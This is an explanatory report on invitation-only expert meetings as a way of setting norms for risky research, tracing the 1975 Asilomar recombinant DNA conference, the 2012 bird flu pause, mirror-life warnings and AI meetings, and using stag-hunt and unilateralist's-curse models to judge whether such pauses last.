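# Invitation-only expert meetings as a way of setting norms for risky technologies

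## What these meetings are and how to judge them

An invitational convening is a meeting where the organisers choose every guest, usually a few dozen to a few hundred people, and the guests try to reach a shared position. Since the 1970s scientists have used such meetings to agree on rules for research that might be dangerous, often before any government had rules of its own. The model is the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, where about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, agreed on terms for experiments with recombinant DNA. Others have since used the format, and several times the same venue, for meetings on climate engineering, the editing of human embryos and artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that runs the best-known AI meetings, calls its conferences "invite-only" in its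 *Asilomar AI Principles*.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that combines pieces from different organisms. A researcher cuts the molecule with a restriction enzyme, joins a fragment to a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) and puts the ring into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. The work became much easier in 1972, when researchers found that one such enzyme leaves "sticky" ends, which join readily to any other end cut in the same way. The usual host was a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, and other strains of that species live in the human gut. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) recounts microbiologists' alarm that a laboratory strain carrying virus genes might come into contact with these other strains in somebody's intestines.

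A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a field expect each other to follow, whether or not a law backs it. Psychologists and philosophers add that social sanctions keep such rules in place, a point central to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*. So even a signed text is not yet a norm on its own. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the physician who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, gives a small early example. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted to share his hybrid viruses only with researchers who first signed a memorandum on precautions. The NIH agreed, but some of the researchers who signed did not follow the memorandum.

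Many of these meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, written by the London policy institute of that name. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else attended. This lets a company scientist or an official think aloud without having to defend the thought in public. Organisers apply the name loosely. The hosts of the 2015 AI meeting in Puerto Rico took the Rule to mean that no one's statements would be shared without permission, which is stricter than the Rule itself (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). They also posted a group photograph with names, although the Rule keeps attendance confidential.

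### How a convening differs from its neighbours

At an ordinary scientific congress, people present results and nobody expects a joint position at the end, though such meetings sometimes produce one. In June 1973, at one of the Gordon conferences (informal week-long summer meetings held at New England schools), biologists heard that colleagues could now splice DNA from different sources. On the last morning, they spent about half an hour on the matter and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the hazards. Fredrickson considers regular gatherings like this the most effective way for scientists to keep watch on one another.

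A public authority chooses a government commission's members, sets its question, and then has to respond to the answer. Britain's Ashby Working Party was close to this type because the Medical Research Council, a public funder, set it up to decide how British science should respond to the American call for a pause in 1974. Hank Greely, a Stanford lawyer who works on bioscience, makes a similar distinction in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*. He defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a halt to their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. He considers the US government's October 2014 funding halt on virus experiments known as gain-of-function research only a "kind of" Asilomar, because officials imposed it.

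An open letter is worded by its drafters, and others then decide whether to sign it, without a meeting or an invitation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* page lists a 2025 letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with more than 106,000 signatures. A text produced at a meeting can also become an open letter afterwards. For example, roughly 157 people attended the 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI, and some 3,500 have signed the resulting principles.

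Public summits are the easiest to confuse with convenings, since the same people often run both. In January 2015 a small group met in Napa, California, to discuss editing human embryos, and in December the national academies of the United States, Britain and China sponsored a three-day summit on it in Washington. Greely, who attended both, writes in Stanford Law School's *The International Summit on Human Gene Editing* that the summit's recommendations were almost identical to those already drawn up in Napa, and that its real achievement was to show the public a scientific community that listened. He meant this as praise, but it also suggests that the substance had been settled in Napa.

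### The main meetings

The head counts in the table are less reliable than they look. For 1975, Fredrickson prints a full list of participants. For the 2010 climate meeting, *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies* (2011) by Leinen, whose organisation sponsored the meeting, reports over 175 people from 15 countries, while Physics Today's *Asilomar meeting asks, what rules for geoengineering?* (2010) puts the number of scientists alone at 200. The Puerto Rico figure comes from counting names in the institute's photograph caption, and the Asilomar 2017 figure comes from counting names in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017). The Napa photograph in the Innovative Genomics Institute's *IGI Bioethics Forum Addresses Concerns About CRISPR Research* shows sixteen people. That fits the published recommendations, which had eighteen authors, two of whom, according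 to the Center for Genetics and Society, had not attended.

The programme of IJCAI, a conference held in summer 2009, gives the number of participants in that year's Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) panel as 25. A page from the Brazilian university UFSC, *Conferência de Asilomar sobre usos éticos de IA*, describes the meeting as closed. The last column of the table names whoever had the power to make the text a requirement, whether or not they used it.

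| Meeting | Convener | Guests | Press | Output | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1973 (tumour viruses) | Paul Berg of Stanford; two US funders paid | About 100 | Not invited | Published proceedings with safety precautions | The funders, through grants |
| Asilomar, 1975 (recombinant DNA) | Committee under Berg, for the National Academy of Sciences | About 150 | 16 journalists, under embargo | Statement on which experiments could resume, and how | NIH, through grants |
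| Asilomar, 2009 (long-term AI) | President of the AAAI | 25 | Closed | Interim report | Nobody; it set no rules |
| Asilomar, 2010 (climate engineering) | Climate Response Fund, with a scientific committee | Over 175 | Admitted, under embargo | Organisers' statement; later, five principles | Research funders and governments |
| Napa, 2015 (embryo editing) | Innovative Genomics Initiative | 16 in photograph | Closed | Recommendations in *Science* | Drug regulators and legislatures |
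| Puerto Rico, 2015 (AI) | Future of Life Institute | 79 in photograph | None | Open letter and research priorities | Nobody; funders could follow the priorities |
| Asilomar, 2017 (AI) | Future of Life Institute | About 157 | No stated policy; speakers approved what was posted | 23 principles | Nobody; employers could adopt them |
| Asilomar, 2025 (biotechnology) | Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute | Over 300 | Journalists among the guests | 27 separate "entreaties" | Nobody; policymakers could take them up |

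The NIH was the main funder of the 1975 meeting, had staff there and paid for much of the research in question. Its new advisory committee adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules the next day. No later meeting in the table had a comparable body ready to adopt its conclusions. Leinen wrote that funders and governments would still have to determine whether they could accommodate the climate principles.

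Two of the meetings also fit the definition imperfectly. The 2009 panel wanted a report as crisp as the one from 1975, but *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), its chairs' interim report, stresses that the likeness is limited, since there was no moratorium and no sudden breakthrough to respond to. The panel produced an assessment. In 2025 the organisers gave up on a single statement. Participants drafted texts for three months afterwards, and Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that each text needed endorsement by at least a tenth of those attending to be published.

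### Two tests

Supporters and skeptics of these meetings tend to talk about different things, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as success or as an excuse.

In this report, a norm is durable if people who were not at the meeting changed their conduct, kept to the change for years, and did so even when it meant giving something up. The attendees' own conduct is poor evidence, because they have already agreed to the norm and most of them came because they cared about the problem. The more important evidence is the conduct of people who were never invited, such as a graduate student in another country. The change has to last for years so that the definition excludes people who comply only until attention fades.

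The condition that a rule be burdensome to follow is the hardest to meet and the most informative, since everyone will comply with a rule that nobody wants to break, whatever the meeting did. Greely remarks that nobody would disagree with one of the 2015 summit's recommendations, to pursue gene editing in cells that patients cannot pass on to their children, so agreement on it says very little about the summit's influence. The 1975 rules did give people a reason to cheat. Participants had to argue with their own universities for new secure laboratories, and by Fredrickson's account the rules were not substantively relaxed until the end of 1978.

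A meeting excused inaction if a stronger rule was under discussion, somebody cited the meeting as a reason not to adopt it, and no rule of equal strength followed. All three conditions are needed because it is easy to suspect a meeting of this without evidence. Before the climate meeting of 2010, campaigners circulated a protest, the ETC Group's *SIGN ON! Open Letter Opposing Asilomar Geoengineering Conference*, which objected that a privately organised gathering was about to write "voluntary guidelines" for research they thought was going in the wrong direction. They feared pre-emption, in which a voluntary rule takes away the pressure for a compulsory one. That fear is reasonable, but a protest made before the meeting can't show that pre-emption happened. Showing that requires a particular bill, treaty or ban, and a person on record arguing that the meeting had made it unnecessary. The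 third condition excludes meetings that may have delayed a stronger rule but did not replace it.

One meeting could satisfy both tests by leaving a durable norm about laboratory safety and also serving as an argument against a law covering the same work. Many meetings will satisfy neither. For example, the 2009 panel proposed no rule, and no compulsory rule on AI research was close enough to adoption for the panel to block.

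Both tests look at conduct, regardless of whether the danger was real. Fredrickson insists that the participants at Asilomar in 1975 should not be faulted on the grounds that none of the feared organisms ever appeared. The later medical benefits shouldn't count either, because nobody at the meeting could have known about them.

The tests also leave out an objection that some critics think matters more. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that the real legacy of 1975 was the habit of scientists governing themselves. It argues that this habit won public acquiescence at first, and links it to later distrust. Shobita Parthasarathy, whose *Science* editorial is the subject of the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), suggests that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to take public concerns around the world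 seriously. A norm could fully pass the durability test and still be open to that objection.

### Why the tests are hard to apply

Nobody can know what would have happened without a given meeting. The best-documented case is the 1975 conference. Berg had already shelved his plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli* by early 1972, after a worried telephone call from another biologist and some months of talking to colleagues. In July 1974, seven months before the conference opened, his committee asked the NIH to create an advisory committee and write guidelines. A sceptic can therefore argue that the rules were coming anyway. A defender can answer that the new advisory committee had no agreed text to work from until the conference produced one, which the committee adopted within a day. The dates fit both accounts. The sceptic has the stronger case on whether there would have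 been rules at all, but the defender's case looks stronger on how soon they came and how many biologists accepted them.

Researchers' views can also change because the technology has advanced. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, who co-chaired the 2009 panel, recalled that its members saw no great urgency, but that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had started to work. To judge how far the Puerto Rico meeting made AI researchers worry about safety, one has to separate the meeting's effect from the effect of that progress, and there is no agreed way to do so. Timing helps a little, as does comparison with laboratories that a meeting's text never reached, where such laboratories exist.

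The other difficulty is that failed meetings are forgotten. Asilomar has become a "mythical sort of event", as one speaker told Michigan Public (2025) during the anniversary, and people invoke it for all kinds of purposes. Its imitators are less well remembered. When Greely began writing about Asilomars in 2015, he thought there had been only one. Partway through, he came across the climate meeting, held at the same place five years earlier with Berg as honorary chair and many reporters attending. If a specialist who had just been to Napa could miss that meeting, there are probably others that nobody has found.

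Selective memory can make these meetings seem more successful than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there have been 40 such meetings and four changed how people work. Everyone remembers those four. People also remember four of the 36 that changed nothing, perhaps because someone famous came. A survey of the remembered meetings would find that half succeeded, when the true figure is one in ten.

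The table above has the same defect, since it includes only meetings that left a record, and conveners write most of the records. In the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), for instance, the organisers call their own principles among the most influential of their kind.

People can also overlook a meeting's successes because they have forgotten the meeting. The 2009 panel produced no rule, but its co-chair Eric Horvitz came away thinking that the questions were too large for a single setting and needed a long-term programme of study, as he explains in Microsoft's *AI100 framing memo* (2016). The study that followed has a different name, and few readers of its reports would credit the weekend meeting at Asilomar.

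## Getting researchers to pause before any rules exist

On 28 June 1971, Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Paul Berg with the concerns that led Berg to shelve his experiment. Janet Mertz, a member of Berg's group at Stanford, was taking a summer course that Pollack taught at the laboratory. She had described the group's plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Pollack told Berg that he should at least keep such genes out of a bacterium that grows in the human gut. By Fredrickson's account, Pollack later called the idea a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

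Pollack also considered objecting publicly. He and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science* proposing that biologists ask whether certain experiments needed to be done at all. They never sent it. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) explains that they feared retaliation from the laboratory's director, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The first halt to recombinant DNA work therefore began as a private objection and bound only Berg.

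Berg was annoyed, but he kept asking people what they thought. At a summer school in Sicily that year, about eighty biologists sat up with him until midnight, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering (Cassata and de Chadarevian 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). In the autumn he told his co-workers that they would postpone putting the virus into *E. coli*. It probably mattered that the objection came from outside his laboratory. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) collects remarks by Berg, Watson and others that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were doubtful. Pollack admitted he would probably have rationalised his worry away if his own work had been at stake.

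Berg also asked Pollack to help arrange a meeting on tumour viruses, which became the Asilomar meeting of January 1973. The experts there found no evidence that such viruses had caused cancer in people, even among the several million who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

### From one experiment to a whole field

Berg's restraint mattered only while few others could do the experiment. His method of joining DNA took several enzymes and considerable skill. At the Gordon conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described a method that needed just one enzyme to cut the DNA. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Late that afternoon, two Cambridge researchers, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale,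 to make time to discuss the hazards, which led to the vote on the last morning.

In an account that Grace reprints, Singer recalled that an overwhelming majority voted to write to the Academy, and a smaller but still substantial majority then voted to publish the letter. Some voters seem to have wanted experts to look into the problem without the public hearing about it. The Singer-Söll letter, dated 17 July 1973, appeared in *Science* that September. Singer and Söll warned of hybrid plasmids and viruses whose behaviour nobody could predict, and they asked for a committee but did not ask anyone to stop.

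The Academy moved slowly. Singer suggested Berg as the committee's head, and in January 1974 Berg said he would begin with a one-day planning meeting of fewer than ten people. By then he had held off on his own tumour-virus experiment for more than two years, and this had not made the world safer. Other scientists were constantly telephoning him for the materials. In Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the affair, Berg remembers callers who described "some kind of horror experiment" and had not thought about the danger. Some were planning the same experiment he had given up, and he was "really shocked", he says in Time's *Doomsday*. A student in his own laboratory went behind his back to help Boyer and his partner, Stanley Cohen, copy frog genes in bacteria.

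### The day at MIT and the Berg letter

On 17 April 1974, Berg met six biologists he had chosen at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: Watson, David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. Singer could not come. Berg remembered Zinder saying that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments, and the group decided to do more or less that. Watson suggested also announcing an international meeting, hoping to keep the delay short.

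They released their text at a press conference on 18 July, and it appeared in *Science* on 26 July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). Historians usually call it the Berg letter. The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

- Building new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria an antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make a toxin, which their strain did not already have. This included plasmids combining resistances to medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature.
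- Joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The ban on joining animal-virus DNA covered Berg's abandoned experiment but not the frog-gene work. For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, the signatories asked only that people weigh their plans carefully. This let a large part of the field carry on. Grace notes that the drafters kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that others would accept it.

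Eleven people signed: the seven who had met at MIT, plus Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness. The letter's notes cite experiments by each of the last four, some then unpublished. The leaders of the field were therefore offering to hold back their own work, unlike most signatories of the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, who had no such work to stop. Berg and colleagues also admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. They set no end date, but they called for the international meeting early in 1975, so everybody knew roughly how long the pause would last. At that meeting, held at Asilomar, the guests replaced the pause with graded precautions.

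The committee presented its recommendations in person as well as publishing them in *Science*. In May 1974 Nathans presented them to a European workshop in Ghent, where the audience broadly agreed, and Baltimore presented them at Cold Spring Harbor shortly afterwards. Some Europeans were still suspicious. Charles Weissmann, who ran a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled one person telling him that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop". This person said the Americans had their first interesting results and would probably go on exploring them while the moratorium kept everyone else out.

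Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the pause was "universally observed" despite widespread consternation. The same phrase appears in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Grace says much the same, but her endnote leads back to an article by Berg. Nobody was enforcing the pause, and this repeated claim that researchers kept to it seems to rest largely on the word of the people who called for it.

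The claim that researchers all observed the pause is probably true, or nearly true. The pause covered a narrow set of experiments for about seven months, and biologists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, so a breach would have been hard to hide for long. A researcher could still have done the work in secret and published after the pause ended. Baltimore set aside his own polio studies. The complaints are better evidence than the praise, because people who were secretly ignoring the pause would have had less reason to complain. Watson soon thought himself a "jackass" for having signed, and later said he was depressed because he couldn't see when his laboratory would be able to start its experiments.

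### Why a pause is a coordination problem

Berg's experience between 1971 and 1974 shows the difficulty, and an example with invented numbers illustrates it. Suppose ten laboratories are each deciding whether to postpone a dangerous experiment. Pausing is worth 8 to a laboratory if all the others pause too, because the danger is avoided and nobody falls behind. If any other laboratory goes ahead, pausing is worth 0, because the organism now exists and the cautious laboratory has fallen behind. Going ahead is worth 6 whatever the others do.

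Let *q* be the chance that all the others pause. Pausing is then worth 8*q* on average, which is more than 6 only if *q* is above 75%. Every laboratory would prefer that they all pause, but one with moderate doubts about the others does better by going ahead. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but any of whom may leave to chase a hare. Either a pause or a race will hold if everyone expects it.

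Even small doubts about the other laboratories can be enough to make pausing a bad choice. If each of the nine others is 95% likely to pause, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.95⁹, or 63%, which is too low for pausing to make sense. If each is 99% likely to pause, the chance is 91%, which is high enough. The table shows how reliable each laboratory would need to be for *q* to reach 75% in larger fields.

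| Other laboratories | All pause, if each is 95% reliable | All pause, if each is 99% reliable | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63% | 91% | 96.9% |
| 29 | 23% | 75% | 99.0% |
| 99 | Under 1% | 37% | 99.7% |

If a laboratory is 99% sure that each of its 29 rivals will pause, the chance that all of them will is 74.7%, just under the threshold. On these numbers, the laboratory should still go ahead.

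A meeting can help without changing anyone's payoffs. The guests watch their rivals commit, and know that their rivals are watching them too. If this raises everyone's confidence in everyone else from 95% to 99%, a field of ten goes from racing to pausing. But an invitation-only meeting has this effect mainly on those who attend. If ten of thirty laboratories attend and become 99% reliable, while the other twenty remain at 95%, a laboratory that attended faces a 33% chance that all the others pause, compared with 23% without a meeting. That is still far too low for a pause, which suggests that the trips to Ghent and Cold Spring Harbor mattered as much as the day at MIT.

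The size of the field also matters. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus was easier in the 1970s because molecular biology was small. He adds that fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make one harder today. In the example, if competition raises the value of going ahead from 6 to 7, a laboratory needs to be 87.5% sure that the others will wait before it does the same. If going ahead while everyone else waits is worth more than 8, trust no longer helps, because a laboratory does better by going ahead even when it is certain that the others will wait. A funder, or someone else with power over the laboratories, then has to change the payoffs. The person who grumbled to Weissmann about a closed shop suspected the Americans of going ahead while others waited.

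Real laboratories are less independent than the ones in the table. They share funders, train each other's students and hear the same gossip, so they tend to keep to a pause or abandon it together. This makes a pause in a large field somewhat more likely to hold than the table suggests. The assumption that a single defector makes the pause fail is also too pessimistic for many technologies, though it seems about right for an organism that might copy itself and spread.

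### The unilateralist's curse

In the stag hunt, the laboratories agree about the danger and merely distrust one another. Often they disagree about the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that honest disagreement can defeat restraint even when nobody is selfish. In their model each of *N* groups estimates how good some initiative would be for the world. Each estimate contains a random error, and a group acts if its own estimate comes out positive. Suppose the initiative is really harmful, and each group has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

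1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of five groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to proceed, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten groups it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. The risk rises even if no group becomes more reckless, because the most optimistic group effectively makes the decision, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

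Pollack and Cobb give the example of a single Canadian team that rebuilt the horsepox virus, a close relative of smallpox, in 2016. Its work implied that someone could bring smallpox back.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can share their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can also give their own judgement less weight, since being the only group that wants to go ahead is a reason to doubt it. In one version of the model, with four groups, each should act only if it estimates the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero. Or they can keep their own opinions but follow a collective decision about what to do. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), sums up this policy as "comply in action, defy in thought". Watson's behaviour in 1974 was a fair example, though he was bad-tempered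 about it.

A meeting can make all of these easier, because it brings together the people who might go ahead and those who think they shouldn't. But the curse also works in reverse. Where any one person can block an initiative, the most pessimistic person decides, and a useful experiment may never happen. A critic of the 1974 pause could say that biologists had adopted the risk estimate of their most frightened colleagues. That criticism is only partly fair, because Berg's committee could not block anything and needed everyone else to go along.

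Another objection is historical. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that past experience does not clearly support their principle. This counts against deferring to the group as a general habit, but less so when nobody can undo a mistake, which is the kind of case that worried Pollack.

### Bird flu in 2012

Virologists paused work on making bird flu more transmissible only after the experiments that alarmed people had been done. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. In January 2012, 40 virologists, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause on such work while laboratories improved their safety procedures. Ten years later, Pollack and Cobb called it the only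 time since Asilomar that scientists had decided not to do potentially dangerous experiments.

The pause was fairly easy to coordinate because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders had signed, and it was to last only two months. Deciding whether to publish the two papers was harder. A US advisory board wanted them printed without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) called 22 people to Geneva, mostly flu researchers and public-health specialists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay and extending the pause in the meantime. Both papers appeared that year, and the virologists ended the pause themselves in January 2013.

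One optimistic researcher can do the most damage by publishing, because nobody can withdraw a published method. Holding back also achieves little if another group has made the same discovery. When two groups separately worked out how to build a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, Kevin Esvelt kept his version to himself for a month and a group in San Diego considered not publishing theirs. The Geneva meeting at least settled whether to publish both flu papers together. But its members were mostly flu specialists, including the two whose papers were in question, so the group had a stake in the decision.

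The virologists kept their pause for six times as long as they had promised, but it did not become a lasting norm. In June 2014, four months before the US government halted funding for such work, US and Japanese scientists used bird-flu sequences to make a new virulent virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Pollack and Cobb blame the lack of an overall authority to decide whether the research is safe and needed. In 1974 Berg's committee had asked the NIH to create a body that could take over when the pause ended, but the virologists had nothing comparable. Pollack and Cobb also complain that the virologists, like the biologists at Asilomar, discussed only safety and never whether the experiments were worth doing, which was the question in Pollack's unsent letter.

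### Mirror life

The newest attempt concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules can come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living cells overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes the fear that antibodies and antibiotics might not work against such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to check it.

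In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, together with a long technical report. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, an article in the French national research agency's magazine, CNRS Le journal, describes the report as recommending a moratorium. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who co-wrote the warning, had been trying to build a mirror cell but gave it up, much as Berg gave up his experiment. The campaigners then made their case to other scientists in meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September.

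By Ireland's account, no research group is known to be working on a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects in the past, some as recently as 2019. Experts think that making one would take another 10 to 30 years. Under these conditions, hardly anyone has to give anything up to observe a pause, so compliance is little evidence of how strong the pause is.

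Scientists disagree over what else to restrict. The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone" considers mirror life a very bad idea, but many biologists make mirror molecules. Mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions, which makes them promising as drugs. Other biologists are trying to build a normal cell from scratch. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group of experts, warned that such related research might unintentionally make a mirror cell possible. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board added that laboratories had already made several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and that further progress could enable a wider range of people to try building one.

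Some scientists object to restrictions this early. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, has compared them to banning the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou builds mirror enzymes, defends research on mirror molecules as separate from trying to make a mirror organism.

The objectors are right about what an early rule would sacrifice, but the unilateralist's curse favours acting early. If a hundred groups could build a mirror bacterium, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. A rule that stops work at an earlier step, while only a few groups can reach it, has to restrain far fewer people, though these are also the people whose drug development and careers it would threaten. Almost everyone will sign a rule that covers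 only the finished organism, but that rule will matter only once many more laboratories are able to break it.

A later rule would be easier to trust if violations could be detected. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reported in November that there may now be a way to detect mirror life, though nobody has yet had the chance to test it on actual mirror life.

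## Choosing the guests and the questions

Stanley Cohen came close to publishing a rival to the Berg letter in 1974 because Berg had left him off the committee that wrote it. When Cohen heard that Berg was forming the committee, he asked to join, and Berg reportedly told him it was for people who worked on cancer. The day after the committee's seven members met at MIT, Baltimore told Cohen that nobody there was an expert on plasmids, Cohen's own field. Cohen feared that the committee would single out his kind of research. According to Fredrickson, who draws on the journalist John Lear, Cohen threatened to write his own letter and asked Boyer to join him. Berg then asked Cohen to sign the committee's letter, and later invited Boyer, Davis and Hogness to sign too.

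Cohen could force his way in because he had experiments to hold back and a partner who might follow him. A hospital doctor or laboratory cleaner worried about the same experiments had nothing comparable to bargain with.

### Who came in 1975

The organisers of the Asilomar conference met on 10 September 1974 and first discussed foreign guests. They decided to add two Europeans to their group: Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge, and Niels Jerne, who chaired the council of the European Molecular Biology Organization. Berg asked for suggestions but decided the final guest list himself. Fredrickson reports about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, although the list he prints has 54 people from 15 countries besides the United States. None of those 54 worked in Africa, Latin America, China or India.

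Baltimore told the guests that the organisers had invited them for their expertise or their involvement in the science. Most were molecular biologists. Officials from the NIH and the National Science Foundation also came, as did a few scientists from companies including Merck, General Electric and the drug firm Searle. One of the four lawyers, Daniel Singer, was Maxine Singer's husband and an officer of the Hastings Institute, a bioethics centre. He chose the speakers for the legal panel. Sixteen journalists watched. Nobody on the list came from an environmental group or a trade union, though technicians were among the people most likely to be infected by any organism that escaped.

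The guest list also had scientific gaps. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British public-health laboratory and had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, called his fellow guests "innocents abroad" because only a handful had handled dangerous microbes. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute regretted the absence of ecologists. Matthew Meselson of Harvard had isolated the first restriction enzyme and helped bring about President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons, yet he seems never to have been considered. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, found no sign of a possible invitation in Meselson's or Berg's papers, and notes that nobody has yet studied how Berg chose the guests.

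Anderson's complaint suggests that a meeting of researchers can be too strict about research as well as too lenient. He and a British colleague, William Smith, brought evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group had made similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for the guests to think them through. Scientists concluded only in 1977, at a meeting at Falmouth, that there was no serious hazard of the strain becoming a dangerous germ. With more specialists in infectious disease, the conference might have written looser rules.

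Invitation-only meetings also miss some of the opposition, because people who object to them can decline to come. Jerne took no part in the planning and missed the conference. He told Berg afterwards that he had been in bed with a fever. A colleague, John Tooze, remembered a more complicated excuse, including Jerne's view that "the whole damn thing was wrong" because scientists should be free to do the science they wanted. Berg still regretted his absence. Cobb suspects that Jerne, had he attended, might have strengthened Watson and the others who opposed any declaration.

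### The critics who stayed away

On the third morning the guests received copies of a letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of protests against the Vietnam War. Its nine signatories, all from Harvard, MIT or Boston University, included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. The *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* asked the guests to extend the pause until there were ways to widen public participation. The signatories did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter, and Brenner said a year later that most people had read it and thrown it away.

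Berg had invited Beckwith, who did not come. Jonathan King of MIT, another signatory, said that having one left-winger among 150 guests would have been "a set-up". His worry was reasonable, since one critic was unlikely to have changed the result and the organisers could have cited his presence afterwards as proof that they had listened. But because Beckwith stayed away, the guests could only read the group's case. Brenner thought the absence was a real loss, and he also noticed that the graduate students at the conference hardly spoke.

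Science for the People's later article *Dealing With Experts* divided the subject into the supposed benefits of the research, its probable uses and its accidental hazards. The conference organisers had concentrated on the hazards and even asked the working groups to say little about benefits.

### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the conference by setting aside two subjects. One was altering human genes, which he thought would lead to moral arguments that the guests could not settle that week. The other was biological warfare. He said that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for it, but that the meeting had not been designed to deal with that question.

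Berg had been in a discussion without such limits in Sicily in 1971. The late-night argument was about ethics and human engineering, and young Europeans in the audience were thinking of Hitler. According to Lear, whom Cobb quotes, Berg wanted to talk about health hazards but could not get a chance to speak.

The organisers' reasons for excluding weapons are less clear. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises an article in *Nature*, reports that they feared an alarmist overreaction and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered the subject. Cobb's archival evidence casts doubt on the second reason. Shortly after the conference, Baltimore said at another meeting that an international treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea, and an official from the US arms control agency telephoned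 to tell him that the convention already covered the development of new weapons. This suggests that he had not been relying on the convention in February.

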